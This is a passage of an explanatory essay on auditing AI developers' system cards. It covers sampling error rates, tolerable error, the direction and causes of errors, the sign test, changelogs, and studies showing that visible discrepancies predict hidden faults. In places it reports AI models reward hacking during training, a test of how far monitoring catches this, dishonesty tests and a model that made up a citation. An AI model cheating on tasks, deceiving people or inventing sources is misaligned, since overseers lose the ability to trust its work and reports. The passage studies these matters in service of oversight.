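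The upper limit also needs adjusting for missed errors. Dividing 12.4% by 0.75 gives about 17%, so a checker who found errors in 5% of the sample can't rule out a true rate more than three times as high.

### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose the checker had found no errors in the 60 claims. The projected error rate would be zero, but some of the 160 claims could still be wrong. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of drawing 60 correct claims would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 4.9%.

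The rule of three says that when a sample of *n* items contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. For 60 claims, the limit is 5%. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It assumes that the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only 75% of errors, the limit rises to about 6.5%.

Auditors use the same arithmetic to choose sample sizes. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large accounting firms about how they test companies' internal controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. The firms usually planned on finding no errors, and the confidence levels and error rates they chose implied samples of 22 to 59 items. If 5% of items are wrong, a sample of 59 will contain no errors slightly less than 5% of the time. Finding no errors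 in a sample of 22 gives 90% confidence that the error rate is below 10%.

The rule of three also shows that small samples are poor at detecting rare problems. If an auditor inspects 100 random items from a model's training records and a fault affects 8% of the items, as one real training fault did, the chance of finding at least one faulty item is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. If the fault affects only 0.01% of the items, the chance is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%.

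Anthropic's September card reports certain kinds of misbehavior in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. To support that figure with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to read about 30,000 random outputs (3 ÷ 0.0001) and find no misbehavior. If the auditor sometimes failed to recognize misbehavior, they would have to read more.

### Tolerable error

An error rate is easier to interpret if the checker has decided in advance the highest rate they would accept, which auditors call the tolerable rate. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less for an auditor who wants to rely heavily on a control without doing other tests, and 10% or more for one who has other evidence. Nobody has set such a rate for system cards, and the right one depends on how the reader will use the card. Someone choosing a chatbot for office work can tolerate more errors than a regulator deciding whether to allow a release.

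The auditor then compares the tolerable rate with the sample result, allowing for the chance that the sample has a lower error rate than the population it came from. If the tolerable rate is 5%, the PCAOB accepts a sample of 60 with no errors and suggests rejecting one with two or more. It doesn't say what to do about a single error, but one error would put the 95% upper limit on the population's error rate at nearly 8%, so a strict auditor would reject that sample too.

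Suppose the checker of the invented card had set the tolerable error rate at 10%. The projected rate is 5%, or 6.7% after allowing for missed errors, so the card's error rate is probably tolerable. But the upper limits are 12% and 17%, so the checker can't say that with 95% confidence. If the tolerable rate were 15%, the card would pass only if the checker ignored missed errors.

The obvious remedy is to test more claims. If the checker tested another 60 and found no further errors, the total would be 3 in 120, with an upper limit of about 6%, or 8% after allowing for missed errors. Two of the firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues let auditors double the sample when they expect it to help. Another firm usually doesn't extend the sample, because its auditors expect to keep finding errors. A checker who extends the sample only after a bad result gives the document two chances to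 pass, so the real confidence is somewhat below 95%. The checker can correct for this if the second stage is decided in advance.

The tolerable rate treats all errors alike, so it shouldn't decide the fate of claims that the safety conclusion depends on.

### Dismissing an error as an anomaly

Developers tend to describe an error as a one-off. If the checker agrees to leave one of the three errors out of the projection, the projected rate falls from 5% to 3.3%, the estimated total falls from 8 to about 5, and the upper limit falls from 12% to 10%. If the tolerable rate is close to 10%, excluding that error could decide the outcome.

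The AUASB's edition of the auditing standard ISA 530 lets an auditor treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must be highly certain that the error isn't representative and must do extra work to show that it doesn't affect the remaining items.

Suppose a developer explains that a wrong score came from a script that ran once, for one table. The checker could ask for the script, confirm that it produced no other numbers in the document, and recalculate the rest of the table. If everything else is right, the checker has a decent case for calling the error an anomaly. A public checker will rarely have enough access to do this and should usually leave the error in the estimate.

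A mistake that a reader happens to catch after publication still counts toward the error rate, even if the developer corrects it, because the rate is meant to measure how carefully the developer wrote the document. The correction also doesn't show that the mistake was isolated. Anthropic removed the misattributed quotation from the Mythos Preview card, but someone would still have to trace the other quotations to their transcripts to find out whether they are accurate.

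Professional auditors don't apply the rule uniformly. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that it never allows auditors to leave an error out as an anomaly. Another said its teams leave errors out less than half the time and don't need to consult anyone outside the team before doing so. Some teams also fail to project errors that look small, forgetting that a small error in a sample can indicate a large one in the whole account. A reader of system cards who finds three minor mistakes in 60 claims could easily fail to project them to the whole document.

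### Counting claims that turn out to be untestable

ISA 530 requires auditors to count untestable items as errors, which can change the result by even more than an anomaly does. Suppose the developer had taken down the data behind two of the claims that passed. The checker would then have 55 correct claims, 3 wrong ones and 2 that nobody outside the company can test. Dropping the two untestable claims gives an error rate of 5.2% (3/58). Counting them as errors gives 8.3% (5/60), with an upper limit of about 17% before any allowance for missed errors. The PCAOB ordinarily applies the same rule when auditors test controls.

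Counting untestable claims as errors, rather than dropping them, keeps a developer from improving its record by deleting the data behind a wrong score. But web pages also disappear for innocent reasons, and a missing page doesn't make a claim false. The fairest course is to publish the error rate calculated both ways, say why the claims were untestable, and use the higher rate when deciding whether the document has too many errors. If even the higher rate is tolerable, the missing data doesn't matter much.

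### What the projection leaves out

The projection covers only the 160 claims on the invented card that anyone can test, and leaves out the other 240. When a sample covers only part of an account, the PCAOB recommends tolerating less error in that part than in the whole account, to leave room for errors in the rest.

Omissions need a different kind of search. As the PCAOB points out, an auditor can't discover unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor has to start from a source that would include the missing items, such as payments the company made after the end of the year, and trace those payments back to the accounts. A checker of system cards can similarly list the tests in the developer's previous card and look for any missing from the new one. The developer may have had a good reason for dropping a test, but the checker will know to ask. This search might also catch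 some omissions that AI reviewers miss when they read only the finished document.

Applying the 5% error rate to all 400 claims in the card would give 20 errors, but the sample only supports an estimate of 8 errors in the group of claims that the checker sampled from.

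## Judging the cause and direction of each error

Two system cards with the same number of errors can deserve very different amounts of trust. Suppose one developer mistyped eight scores, four of them too high and four too low. Another published eight safety scores that are all too high, although its own results files contain the right numbers. A reader has more reason to doubt the second developer's other claims, especially the flattering ones.

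Auditors also have to consider more than the number of errors. In its sampling standard, the PCAOB tells them to consider what caused each misstatement, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or fraud, and whether it affects other parts of the audit.

### Five causes of error

Most errors in a system card probably have one of these causes:

| Cause | What went wrong | Evidence that points to it |
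|---|---|---|
| Slip of presentation | The developer had the right result but printed it wrongly | The right result appears elsewhere in the document or in the results file |
| Faulty process | The test, grading or calculation gave a wrong number | The printed number matches the results file, but a sound rerun gives another |
| Inherited error | The developer relied on someone else's mistake | The same mistake is in the benchmark, leaderboard or report |
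| Invented material | A person or an AI model made up a source, quotation or result | No original exists |
| Deliberate misstatement | Someone knew the truth and published something else | Messages, drafts or witnesses show that they knew |

The cause of an error matters mainly because it affects how many other claims are likely to be wrong. A typo usually makes one number wrong, but a grading script that counts refusals as correct answers may distort every score it produced, including scores on private tests that no outsider can rerun. A public checker can't tell which error occurred, because either could make the printed score differ from the rerun. An auditor can tell by opening the results file.

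A rerun won't catch every inherited error. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a checker who uses the same key will get the same wrong score as the developer and mark the claim correct. Someone has to read the questions to find the mistake. Every developer who used the benchmark will have the same error, so it is weak evidence that this developer was careless.

It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for an inherited error. An outside organization, Eleos AI Research, assessed the welfare of Claude Mythos Preview for the model's system card. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the card's account of Eleos's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report. The original account was accurate when written if Eleos changed its findings afterward, but if Anthropic worked from an old draft, it should have checked for a newer one.

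Invented material is worse than a typo, even when nobody meant to deceive. Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models made up a citation. If staff draft a system card with the help of such a model, a fake source could get in by accident. Someone who gets a paper's year wrong may well have had the paper open. But a fake citation shows that at least one claim was published without any check, because nobody can have opened a paper that doesn't exist. There may be other unchecked claims in the same document.

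The Mythos Preview card included a quotation that actually came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The quotation was real, but it would have looked invented to anyone searching Mythos Preview's transcripts. In its correction, Anthropic didn't explain how the error happened. If someone pasted from the wrong window, the other quotations are probably attributed correctly. If the software that collected the quotations recorded the wrong model, some of the others may be misattributed too.

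### Errors that made the model look worse

The same card has two charts that seem to have reversed labels. One shows results from a test in which Anthropic asked models whether a made-up thing exists, and then how people use it. Anthropic counted a model as dishonest if it rejected the false premise in the first question but answered the second as if the thing existed. The chart is captioned "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80%, but in the text underneath, Anthropic describes it as the most consistent model and the most likely to push back on false premises.

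Two pages later, a chart of "hallucination rate" (how often models made things up when a tool or file was missing) also shows Mythos Preview with the highest bars, but the text gives it the lowest rate.

An outsider without the raw results can't completely rule out that the charts are right and the text is wrong, which would be much more serious. But Anthropic says it picked the prompts for the hallucination test because Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate on them, so Opus 4.6 should have done badly, and it is odd for another model to have a far higher hallucination rate. The most likely explanation is that someone plotted the share of good answers and labeled it the share of bad ones.

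Anthropic's April 8 list of corrections doesn't mention either chart. A wiki page, jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview*, records more corrections on April 14, so Anthropic may have fixed the labels then.

Deceit is a poor explanation for these errors, because nobody trying to promote a model would deliberately label it the most dishonest one in the chart. The errors are still evidence of weak proofreading, since Anthropic had strong reason to notice charts that made its new model look terrible, but published two of them. The same proofreaders may also have missed flattering mistakes, which are harder to spot.

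OpenAI made a similar mistake when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. One slide gave the model's rate of deception on coding tasks as 50.0%, against 47.4% for an older model, o3, but showed o3's bar about three times as tall as GPT-5's. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's figure to 16.5%. Since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5, the bars matched the corrected figure and the error was only in the label.

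Another slide, which charted scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, had correct labels but incorrect bar heights. OpenAI drew the bar for o3's 69.1% no taller than the bar for GPT-4o's 30.8%. FlowingData, a site about charts, pointed out that a bar for 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%. The error favored GPT-5 because it made o3's score look less than half as high as it was.

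Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed human error by tired people working late. His explanation fits the evidence fairly well. Anyone could see from the slides that the bars and labels didn't match, so this would be a clumsy way to deceive people, and one of the two errors hurt OpenAI. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* quotes Altman but gets the direction of the error in the deception chart backwards, reporting that the chart made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was. Checkers should work out the direction of an error instead of copying it from news coverage.

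### An error that made the evidence look stronger

Anthropic published a separate document with the Mythos Preview card on the risk that the model would act against its developers' wishes. It describes a test of the system that Anthropic uses to watch for bad behavior during training. Anthropic gave the system examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on the task. For about 90% of these examples, the system caught the cheating often enough for it to count as a severe problem.

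In the April 7 version of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had run the monitoring system on a "diverse set" of realistic reward hacks and other data. Three days later, it revised the passage to say that it had tested only "a key component" of the system, and it removed the word "diverse." It kept the 90% figure and the conclusion that the monitoring gives "strong (though not perfect)" visibility into reward hacks.

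The full system might perform better than the component because its other parts could catch more. It might also perform worse, if those parts lose some of what the component finds. Either way, Anthropic had made its evidence look more complete than it was. This error matters more than a reversed label because the safety conclusion depends partly on the monitoring. The public also could not have tested the claim, and readers learned of the error only because Anthropic corrected it.

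Anthropic calls the revision a clarification in its changelog. Readers could have taken another statement to cover all future alignment risks, and a second "clarification" on the same day limited it to failures like those already seen in Mythos Preview. Both changes narrowed a claim that had been too favorable. The cause could be as simple as a writer misunderstanding the team that ran the test. An outsider can't tell, but an auditor could ask the team what it told the writer.

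### The changing scores of GPT-6 Astra

On the afternoon of September 3, 2026, OpenAI published, took down and republished a blog post announcing GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that several scores had changed. Some had changed back by the next evening. In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous model, and FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics.

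| Score | First archived copy | Later on September 3 | Evening of September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's own FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% throughout, so for a while its lead over Fable 5.1 was about 20 points instead of 10.

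OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. It described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of the performance users can get. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because these settings often shift in the last days before a launch.

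Random variation easily explains a change in Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%. It could also explain the difference between the hallucination rates of 4.2% and 2% if the test had few enough questions. With 200 questions, a difference that large would not be unusual, but with 1,000, two independent runs of the same model would differ by that much less than 1% of the time. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of questions, an omission that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained about to Forlini.

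Both models' hallucination rates also fell and rose together, which looks more like a switch between two ways of running or grading the test. Fable 5.1's fall of almost ten points is also well outside "a few percentage points". A change of settings seems the most likely cause in both cases, though that doesn't explain why OpenAI switched.

In one case OpenAI did name a setting. It had raised Sol's score on its internal version of ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then told Forlini that it was considering going back to the lower score, because the higher one came from a level of reasoning that customers can't buy for Sol. Using that level was a fault in the process, and it made Astra's improvement over Sol, the older model, look smaller.

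### Favorable conditions

Some of the most flattering numbers in launch posts are true only under conditions many readers won't notice. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch page for its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles. The foundation that runs the test also measured 99.9%, but only when Astra had an especially powerful set of software tools. With the standard tools, it scored 63%. According to Forlini, OpenAI puts such caveats in footnotes and discloses that its scores are the highest achieved at any level of effort.

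OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench, just ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI later added a note that it had used 477 of the 500 tasks. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score would have been about 71.5%, and if it had solved them all, about 76%. It would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23 to match Opus 4.1.

A checker shouldn't count either score as an error if the developer disclosed the conditions where a reader could reasonably find them. A separate list of the developer's choices of conditions is still useful, because developers also choose the test conditions for their private evaluations, and one that always picks the most favorable conditions in public may do the same in private.

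### The sign test

The sign test is the simplest way to judge whether errors tend to favor the developer. The checker marks each error as favorable or unfavorable to the developer and leaves out any that are neither. If the developer had no tendency either way, each remaining error would be equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable.

Suppose the three errors in the invented system card are a score printed two points too high, a competitor's score that is too low because it came from an old leaderboard, and a citation that leaves out a limitation the cited researchers reported. All three favor the developer. If each error were independent and equally likely to help or hurt the developer, the probability that all three would help is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8.

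The test is much more informative with ten errors. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely patterns of favorable and unfavorable errors. One pattern has ten favorable errors and ten have exactly nine, so the probability of nine or more favorable errors is 11/1,024, or about 1%.

| Errors with a direction | Favorable errors | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% |
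| 8 | 7 or more | 3.5% |
| 10 | 9 or more | 1.1% |

A developer whose card contains only three or four errors cannot fail this test at the usual 5% level, even if every error favors the developer. Pooling the errors from several of the developer's cards would help.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer slants its documents, and that 80% of the errors in a slanted document would favor the developer. Three out of three errors would then be favorable about 51% of the time with slanting and 1/8 (12.5%) of the time without it, a likelihood ratio of about 4. The reader's suspicion should rise from 10% to about 31%, which leaves the probability that the developer is innocent at about 69%, not 1/8.

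The sign test also assumes that the errors are independent. If one person reversed both labels in the Mythos Preview card by making the same mistake twice, the two errors should count as one in the test. They still count as two in the error rate, because both claims are wrong.

The direction of an error can be hard to assign. OpenAI advertises Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench as an achievement, but in a safety assessment the same score is a warning. If a developer accidentally printed 60% instead, the error would hurt its marketing and help its safety argument. For a system card, the safety argument should usually decide the direction. The changes in Astra's hallucination figures were also ambiguous, because its advantage over Sol grew as a ratio, from 2.9 times fewer hallucinations to 4.7, but shrank as a difference, from 8 percentage points to 7.4.

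Among the changes Forlini describes after the post was published, Astra's hallucination rate, Astra's coding score and Fable 5.1's mathematics score all moved in OpenAI's favor, at least temporarily. Two scores on a healthcare test moved against it, with Fable 5.1 rising from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. If each change were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, three or more of the five would favor OpenAI half the time. Forlini also picked the most notable changes, so they aren't a random sample. The direction of the changes is therefore very weak evidence that OpenAI was slanting the figures.

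Even a clear lean in the developer's favor wouldn't prove that anyone intended it. Suppose a developer's staff make ten favorable and ten unfavorable errors in a draft. They check bad results more carefully than good ones, so they catch eight of the unfavorable errors but only five of the favorable ones. The published document will have five favorable errors and two unfavorable ones, even though nobody was dishonest. This still gives readers reason to doubt the claims that nobody outside the developer can test, because the same uneven checking probably affected them too.

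### Error and fraud in auditing standards

Auditors distinguish error from fraud by intent. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. An unintentional misstatement is an error, however large. The standard applies to audits of financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

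The PCAOB expects auditors who discover fraud to consider its implications more broadly than they would for an error. In a system card, for example, a tired employee is about as likely to mistype a score that anyone can check as one that nobody can, but someone falsifying a score on purpose would rather choose one that nobody can check. So if a checker finds a single deliberate falsehood, a low error rate among the other checkable claims gives little reassurance about the uncheckable ones.

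Fraud is also harder to find than error. The IAASB warns that procedures that are effective for finding errors may not be effective for finding fraud, and that fraud by managers is harder to detect than fraud by other employees, because managers can often alter records and override controls. An auditor can catch a mistyped score by comparing it with the results file, but this check won't catch a false score if a manager has also changed the file to match.

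In the standard, the signs of a risk of fraud are incentive or pressure, opportunity, and an attitude that excuses the act. AI developers have plenty of incentive, since high scores help them win customers and recruit researchers, and Forlini mentions that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. Developers also have the opportunity, because they run many of the tests themselves. But nearly all large developers have both, so these signs hardly help a reader decide whether a particular error was deliberate.

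Inconsistent explanations are more useful, and under the IAASB's standard auditors must investigate them. OpenAI first told Forlini that it took down the Astra post because of a bug in its publishing software, and then blamed an internet outage. It also said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores. An auditor would have to ask what happened, although the inconsistency isn't evidence that anyone falsified a score.

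Outsiders seldom get direct evidence of intent, and it may take a long time to emerge. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had inflated its Llama 4 model's scores by testing an internal version instead of the one it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. An outsider testing the released model could have shown that it scored lower than Meta reported, but could not have shown the reason for the difference.

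Auditors may suspect fraud, but they don't decide whether fraud in the legal sense has occurred. Readers of system cards have much less evidence, so they should be at least as careful. They can report that an error favored the developer, that it affected an important claim and that the developer hasn't explained it, without calling it a lie.

### Reading a changelog

Anthropic begins some of its system cards with a changelog, a dated list of what it has changed since publication. The number of entries is a poor measure of how many errors the card contained. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 acquired a changelog two days after it came out. In it, Anthropic lists four corrections of fact:

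- It credited an outside organization, CAIS, for its contribution to a biology test.
- It fixed the description of one chart's results.
- It changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on charts in three sections.
- It changed the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high".

These four entries cover at least six separate claims. Anthropic also switched the card to American spelling and tidied the formatting, changes that a checker should ignore.

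The longest entry records an update rather than an error. Anthropic had changed how Fable 5's safeguards responded to requests for help with building advanced AI models, and it revised the card to match. The old description counts as correct if it was accurate on the day of publication.

None of the four corrections clearly helped or hurt Anthropic's case. The direction of the error is clearer in a single correction to the May card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had written that the model had "a 1M token limit" in one test, when it had an unlimited token budget. (A token is a short piece of text.) A score looks a little more impressive if the model earned it under a limit, so the error slightly favored Anthropic.

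A change described as "clarified" can be an important correction, as the revised passage about the monitoring system shows. Readers who care about a particular claim should compare the old and new wording themselves. Web archives often have the old version.

OpenAI changed the Astra post without announcing it. Readers learned of the changes because an archive had happened to save copies and a journalist compared them. Chen suggested that whenever companies revise a test score, they should report what has changed about the test so that researchers can interpret the new number. For example, a note that Sol's score came from a reasoning level not on sale would have answered the question in advance.

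Logging corrections can make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Suppose two developers each publish a card with 20 errors. The first finds 12 and logs every correction, while the second finds 6 and fixes them silently.

| | Logs corrections | Changes silently |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at publication | 20 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 12 | 6 |
| Errors in the changelog | 12 | 0 |
| Errors still in the card | 8 | 14 |

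Both developers were equally careless at the start, and the first developer's current card is more accurate than the second's. But counting publicly admitted errors makes the first developer look worse, because it has admitted 12 and the second has admitted none. If readers punish the first developer for its log, it will have a good reason to stop keeping one.

The checker can fix this by comparing the same kind of version for both developers. The checker should sample the first published versions, using archived copies, to judge how carefully the developers wrote their cards, and the current versions to decide how far to rely on the cards now. Errors known only from a changelog should be left out of both estimates, but the checker can still use them to judge causes, because the log often includes the right answer.

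Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, opens without a changelog. Anthropic has logged changes to earlier cards within days, so it most likely hadn't yet corrected anything in that copy. A missing changelog would be much weaker evidence that nothing had been corrected if the developer were known to change its figures silently.

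## Evidence that visible errors predict hidden ones

Researchers have studied medical trials, psychology papers and company accounts to see whether the error rate among checked claims reveals anything about the unchecked ones. They count mistakes that any reader could find, then compare the count with some sign of trouble that readers couldn't see or that appeared only later.

### Retracted and unretracted trials

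*Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015) compared 50 retracted trial reports with 50 unretracted ones. The team drew the retracted reports at random from the 263 retracted trials in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and paired each with the preceding unretracted trial from the same journal. Cole also led the study in which 260 readers missed most of the discrepancies in a single paper.

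The team removed all traces of retraction and put the reports in random order. Three scientists who didn't know which reports had been retracted then looked for discrepancies. One report, for example, had groups of five, five and six patients but gave the total as 15. A fourth scientist helped review the findings, and a discrepancy counted only if all four agreed on it.

The 50 retracted reports contained 348 discrepancies, and the 50 unretracted ones contained 131. At least one discrepancy appeared in 42 of the retracted reports (84%) and 24 of the unretracted ones (48%). Finding a discrepancy should therefore multiply the odds that a report belongs to the retracted group by 84/48, or 1.75. Finding none should multiply those odds by 16/52, or about 0.31. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence intervals for these likelihood ratios are wide, at roughly 1.3 to 2.4 for the first and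 0.15 to 0.6 for the second.

Cole and colleagues report an odds ratio of 5.7, which compares a report that has discrepancies with one that has none. It is the likelihood ratio for finding a discrepancy (1.75) divided by the likelihood ratio for finding none (0.31). After finding a discrepancy, a reader who multiplied the odds by 5.7 instead of 1.75 would overestimate them by a factor of more than three.

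Finding no discrepancies in a report moved the odds further than finding one did, but the search was thorough. Three people read each report, typically for about 23 minutes each. Since 62% of the discrepancies were spotted by only one reader, a single reader who finds nothing has learned much less than three who find nothing.

### What retraction measures

Journals retract some papers for reasons unrelated to whether the results are true. A plagiarized result, for example, may be accurate. Of the 50 retracted reports, journals had withdrawn 23 for misconduct, nine for errors, seven for plagiarism and five for duplicate publication. The reason for the other six was unclear.

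The study's evidence could also be circular. *Can you spot the signs of retraction?*, from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, points out that a journal could retract a report because of its discrepancies alone. If that had happened often, the study would show only that visible errors lead to retraction, without showing that they predict hidden ones.

The misconduct cases are a partial test for circularity. Cole and colleagues give the reason for retracting each of the eight reports without discrepancies, and four were retracted for misconduct. So 19 of the 23 misconduct cases (83%) had at least one discrepancy, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.7, almost the same as for the whole group. Critics had also published letters or editorials about six of the retracted reports, and only one mentioned a discrepancy. Circularity therefore probably doesn't explain most of the result,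 though a discrepancy could still have prompted some of the misconduct inquiries.

The comparison group may include unsound reports, since a report can be unsound without being retracted. In a letter to the BMJ, researchers who had raised integrity concerns about 157 trials wrote that, more than five years later, journals had retracted only 22 of them. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, a paper on detecting faulty trials, cites estimates that about 25% of trials have serious flaws. If 25% of Cole's 50 unretracted reports were flawed, and those had discrepancies as often as the retracted ones, then only 36% of the sound reports would have had any, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.75 to about 2.3.

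But retraction also selects for faults that somebody noticed. A careful fabricator leaves fewer contradictions and is less likely to get caught, so discrepancies are probably less common among all false reports than among retracted ones, which would lower the ratio. It's hard to say which of these two biases is larger.

Retraction Watch also warns that the study is retrospective and may not be very useful for predicting retractions. The study was designed so that half of its reports were retracted ones. In a journal that retracts one paper in 500, a ratio of 1.75 would raise the chance of retraction for a paper with a discrepancy to only about one in 290.

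### The reversed legend

A few hours after Cole and colleagues published their paper, a reader noticed that the bars in one diagram were in the opposite order from the legend. The mistake was much like the reversed labels in Anthropic's Mythos Preview card. All five authors had missed it. They apologized, directed readers to the raw data they had already posted, and asked the *BMJ* for a correction, which it soon published.

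It is fair to apply the paper's ratio to the paper itself. A reader who had put the chance that the study was seriously unsound at 5% should have raised it to about 8%. The legend gives no particular reason to think the counts of 42 and 24 were wrong, and anyone worried about them could check the raw data, which would be far better evidence.

The slip does help explain why the ratio is so small. A team that had spent months cataloging other people's contradictions still published one of its own, as had almost half of the authors whose reports were never retracted. Because good researchers make this error so often, it can't do much to distinguish them from bad ones.

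### Discrepancies and reported benefit

A year earlier, many of the same researchers had studied trials that treated heart patients with stem cells from their own bone marrow. In *Discrepancies in autologous bone marrow stem cell trials*, Nowbar, Mielewczik and colleagues (2014) counted 604 discrepancies in 133 reports from 49 trials. They compared each trial's count with the improvement it reported in ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out.

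| Discrepancies in the trial's reports | Trials | Average gain in ejection fraction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −0.4 |
| 1–10 | 24 | 2.1 |
| 11–20 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 21–30 | 3 | 5.7 |
| More than 30 | 5 | 7.7 |

Trials with more contradictions tended to report more benefit, but there were many exceptions. Spearman's correlation between the two, which measures how closely their rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.4.

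This is weaker evidence than the retraction study. The researchers could see each trial's reported benefit while they counted discrepancies, so they may have searched harder in the trials with impressive results. They had also already published the discrepancies in four of the trials, and leaving those trials out lowers the correlation to 0.3. The number of reports per trial ranged from one to 13, and the researchers didn't adjust for this. An exciting result probably leads to more papers, which have more chances to contradict each other even if the result is real.

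A large reported benefit is not necessarily false, either. Nowbar and colleagues suggest that less careful centers might have introduced an unnoticed contaminant that made the treatment work better, though they also suggest that researchers may have felt pressure to get the expected results or rushed to publish before checking everything. The trials without discrepancies showed no benefit, but there were only five, and the confidence interval for those that could be pooled ran from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 4.7. *Comparative effectiveness of mesenchymal stem cell versus bone-marrow mononuclear cell transplantation*, a later analysis of 35 trials, still finds an average gain of about three points.

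Nowbar and colleagues also argue directly that visible errors suggest hidden ones. Eleven trials gave a standard deviation for patients' heart failure grades, which is simple to measure and calculate, and five of the eleven figures were mathematically impossible. If researchers get that wrong almost half the time, the team argues, many of their subtler statistics may be wrong too. The team also found contradictions in some trials' primary endpoints, the main outcomes the trials were meant to measure, so the errors extended to results that researchers might be expected to check most carefully.

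Errors were correlated with bigger claims of success. If that correlation is real, a reader of a system card with many errors would have more reason to doubt its impressive claims than its modest ones.

### Looking at the hidden data

The best way to test whether visible errors predict hidden ones is to inspect the hidden records. John Carlisle, an anesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, did this for some of the trials submitted to the journal. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, Carlisle obtained the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient.

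Carlisle found false data, such as copied blocks of numbers, in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without (2%). He judged 40 of the 153 to be "zombies", so badly flawed that a journal would have retracted them, compared with 3 of the 373. Carlisle could see far more in the trials with spreadsheets, so these figures don't show that those trials were 20 times worse. Nobody knows how many of the other 373 would have failed the same inspection.

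A comparison within the 153 trials is more useful for judging whether visible errors predict hidden ones. Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for a spreadsheet only when something made him suspicious, such as copied text, incredible results or earlier false data from the same authors. He found false data in 8 of the 16 trials he checked this way (50%). The journal then began routinely asking for spreadsheets from the countries that submitted the most papers, and he found false data in 59 of those 137 trials (43%). False data were only slightly more common in the suspicious trials. But with only 16 suspicious trials, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed, and the countries chosen for routine requests weren't typical of the rest.

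Carlisle also calculated how improbable each trial's starting figures were. Random allocation should produce groups with roughly similar average ages and weights, but not suspiciously similar ones. He found the figures extremely improbable in 12 of the 73 trials with false data (16%) and 13 of the other 453 (3%). That gives a likelihood ratio of almost 6, by far the largest in any of these studies.

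Unfortunately, most of the link between improbable figures and false data probably comes from where Carlisle looked. He made most of his early requests for spreadsheets because a trial's figures looked improbable, and he found most of the false data through spreadsheets. Once he accounted for which trials had spreadsheets, the link disappeared. The same could easily happen with system cards. If journalists and auditors investigate the cards that contain embarrassing mistakes, they will find more hidden faults in those cards, even if the tidy ones have just as many.

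Carlisle made all these judgements himself and knew who had written the papers. He says he was less inclined to believe authors who had previously submitted a zombie trial, and he wonders whether personal bias magnified the differences he found between countries.

In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) re-examined 209 of the trials submitted after March 2019. The journal's investigation had found 35 of them to be fatally flawed, and the journal had the patient data for all 35. Bramley and colleagues tested whether anything visible without that data could have identified the flawed trials, including their size, funding, statistical results and advance registration. The flawed trials had somewhat fewer authors and all took place at a single center, but the researchers found no other reliable difference.

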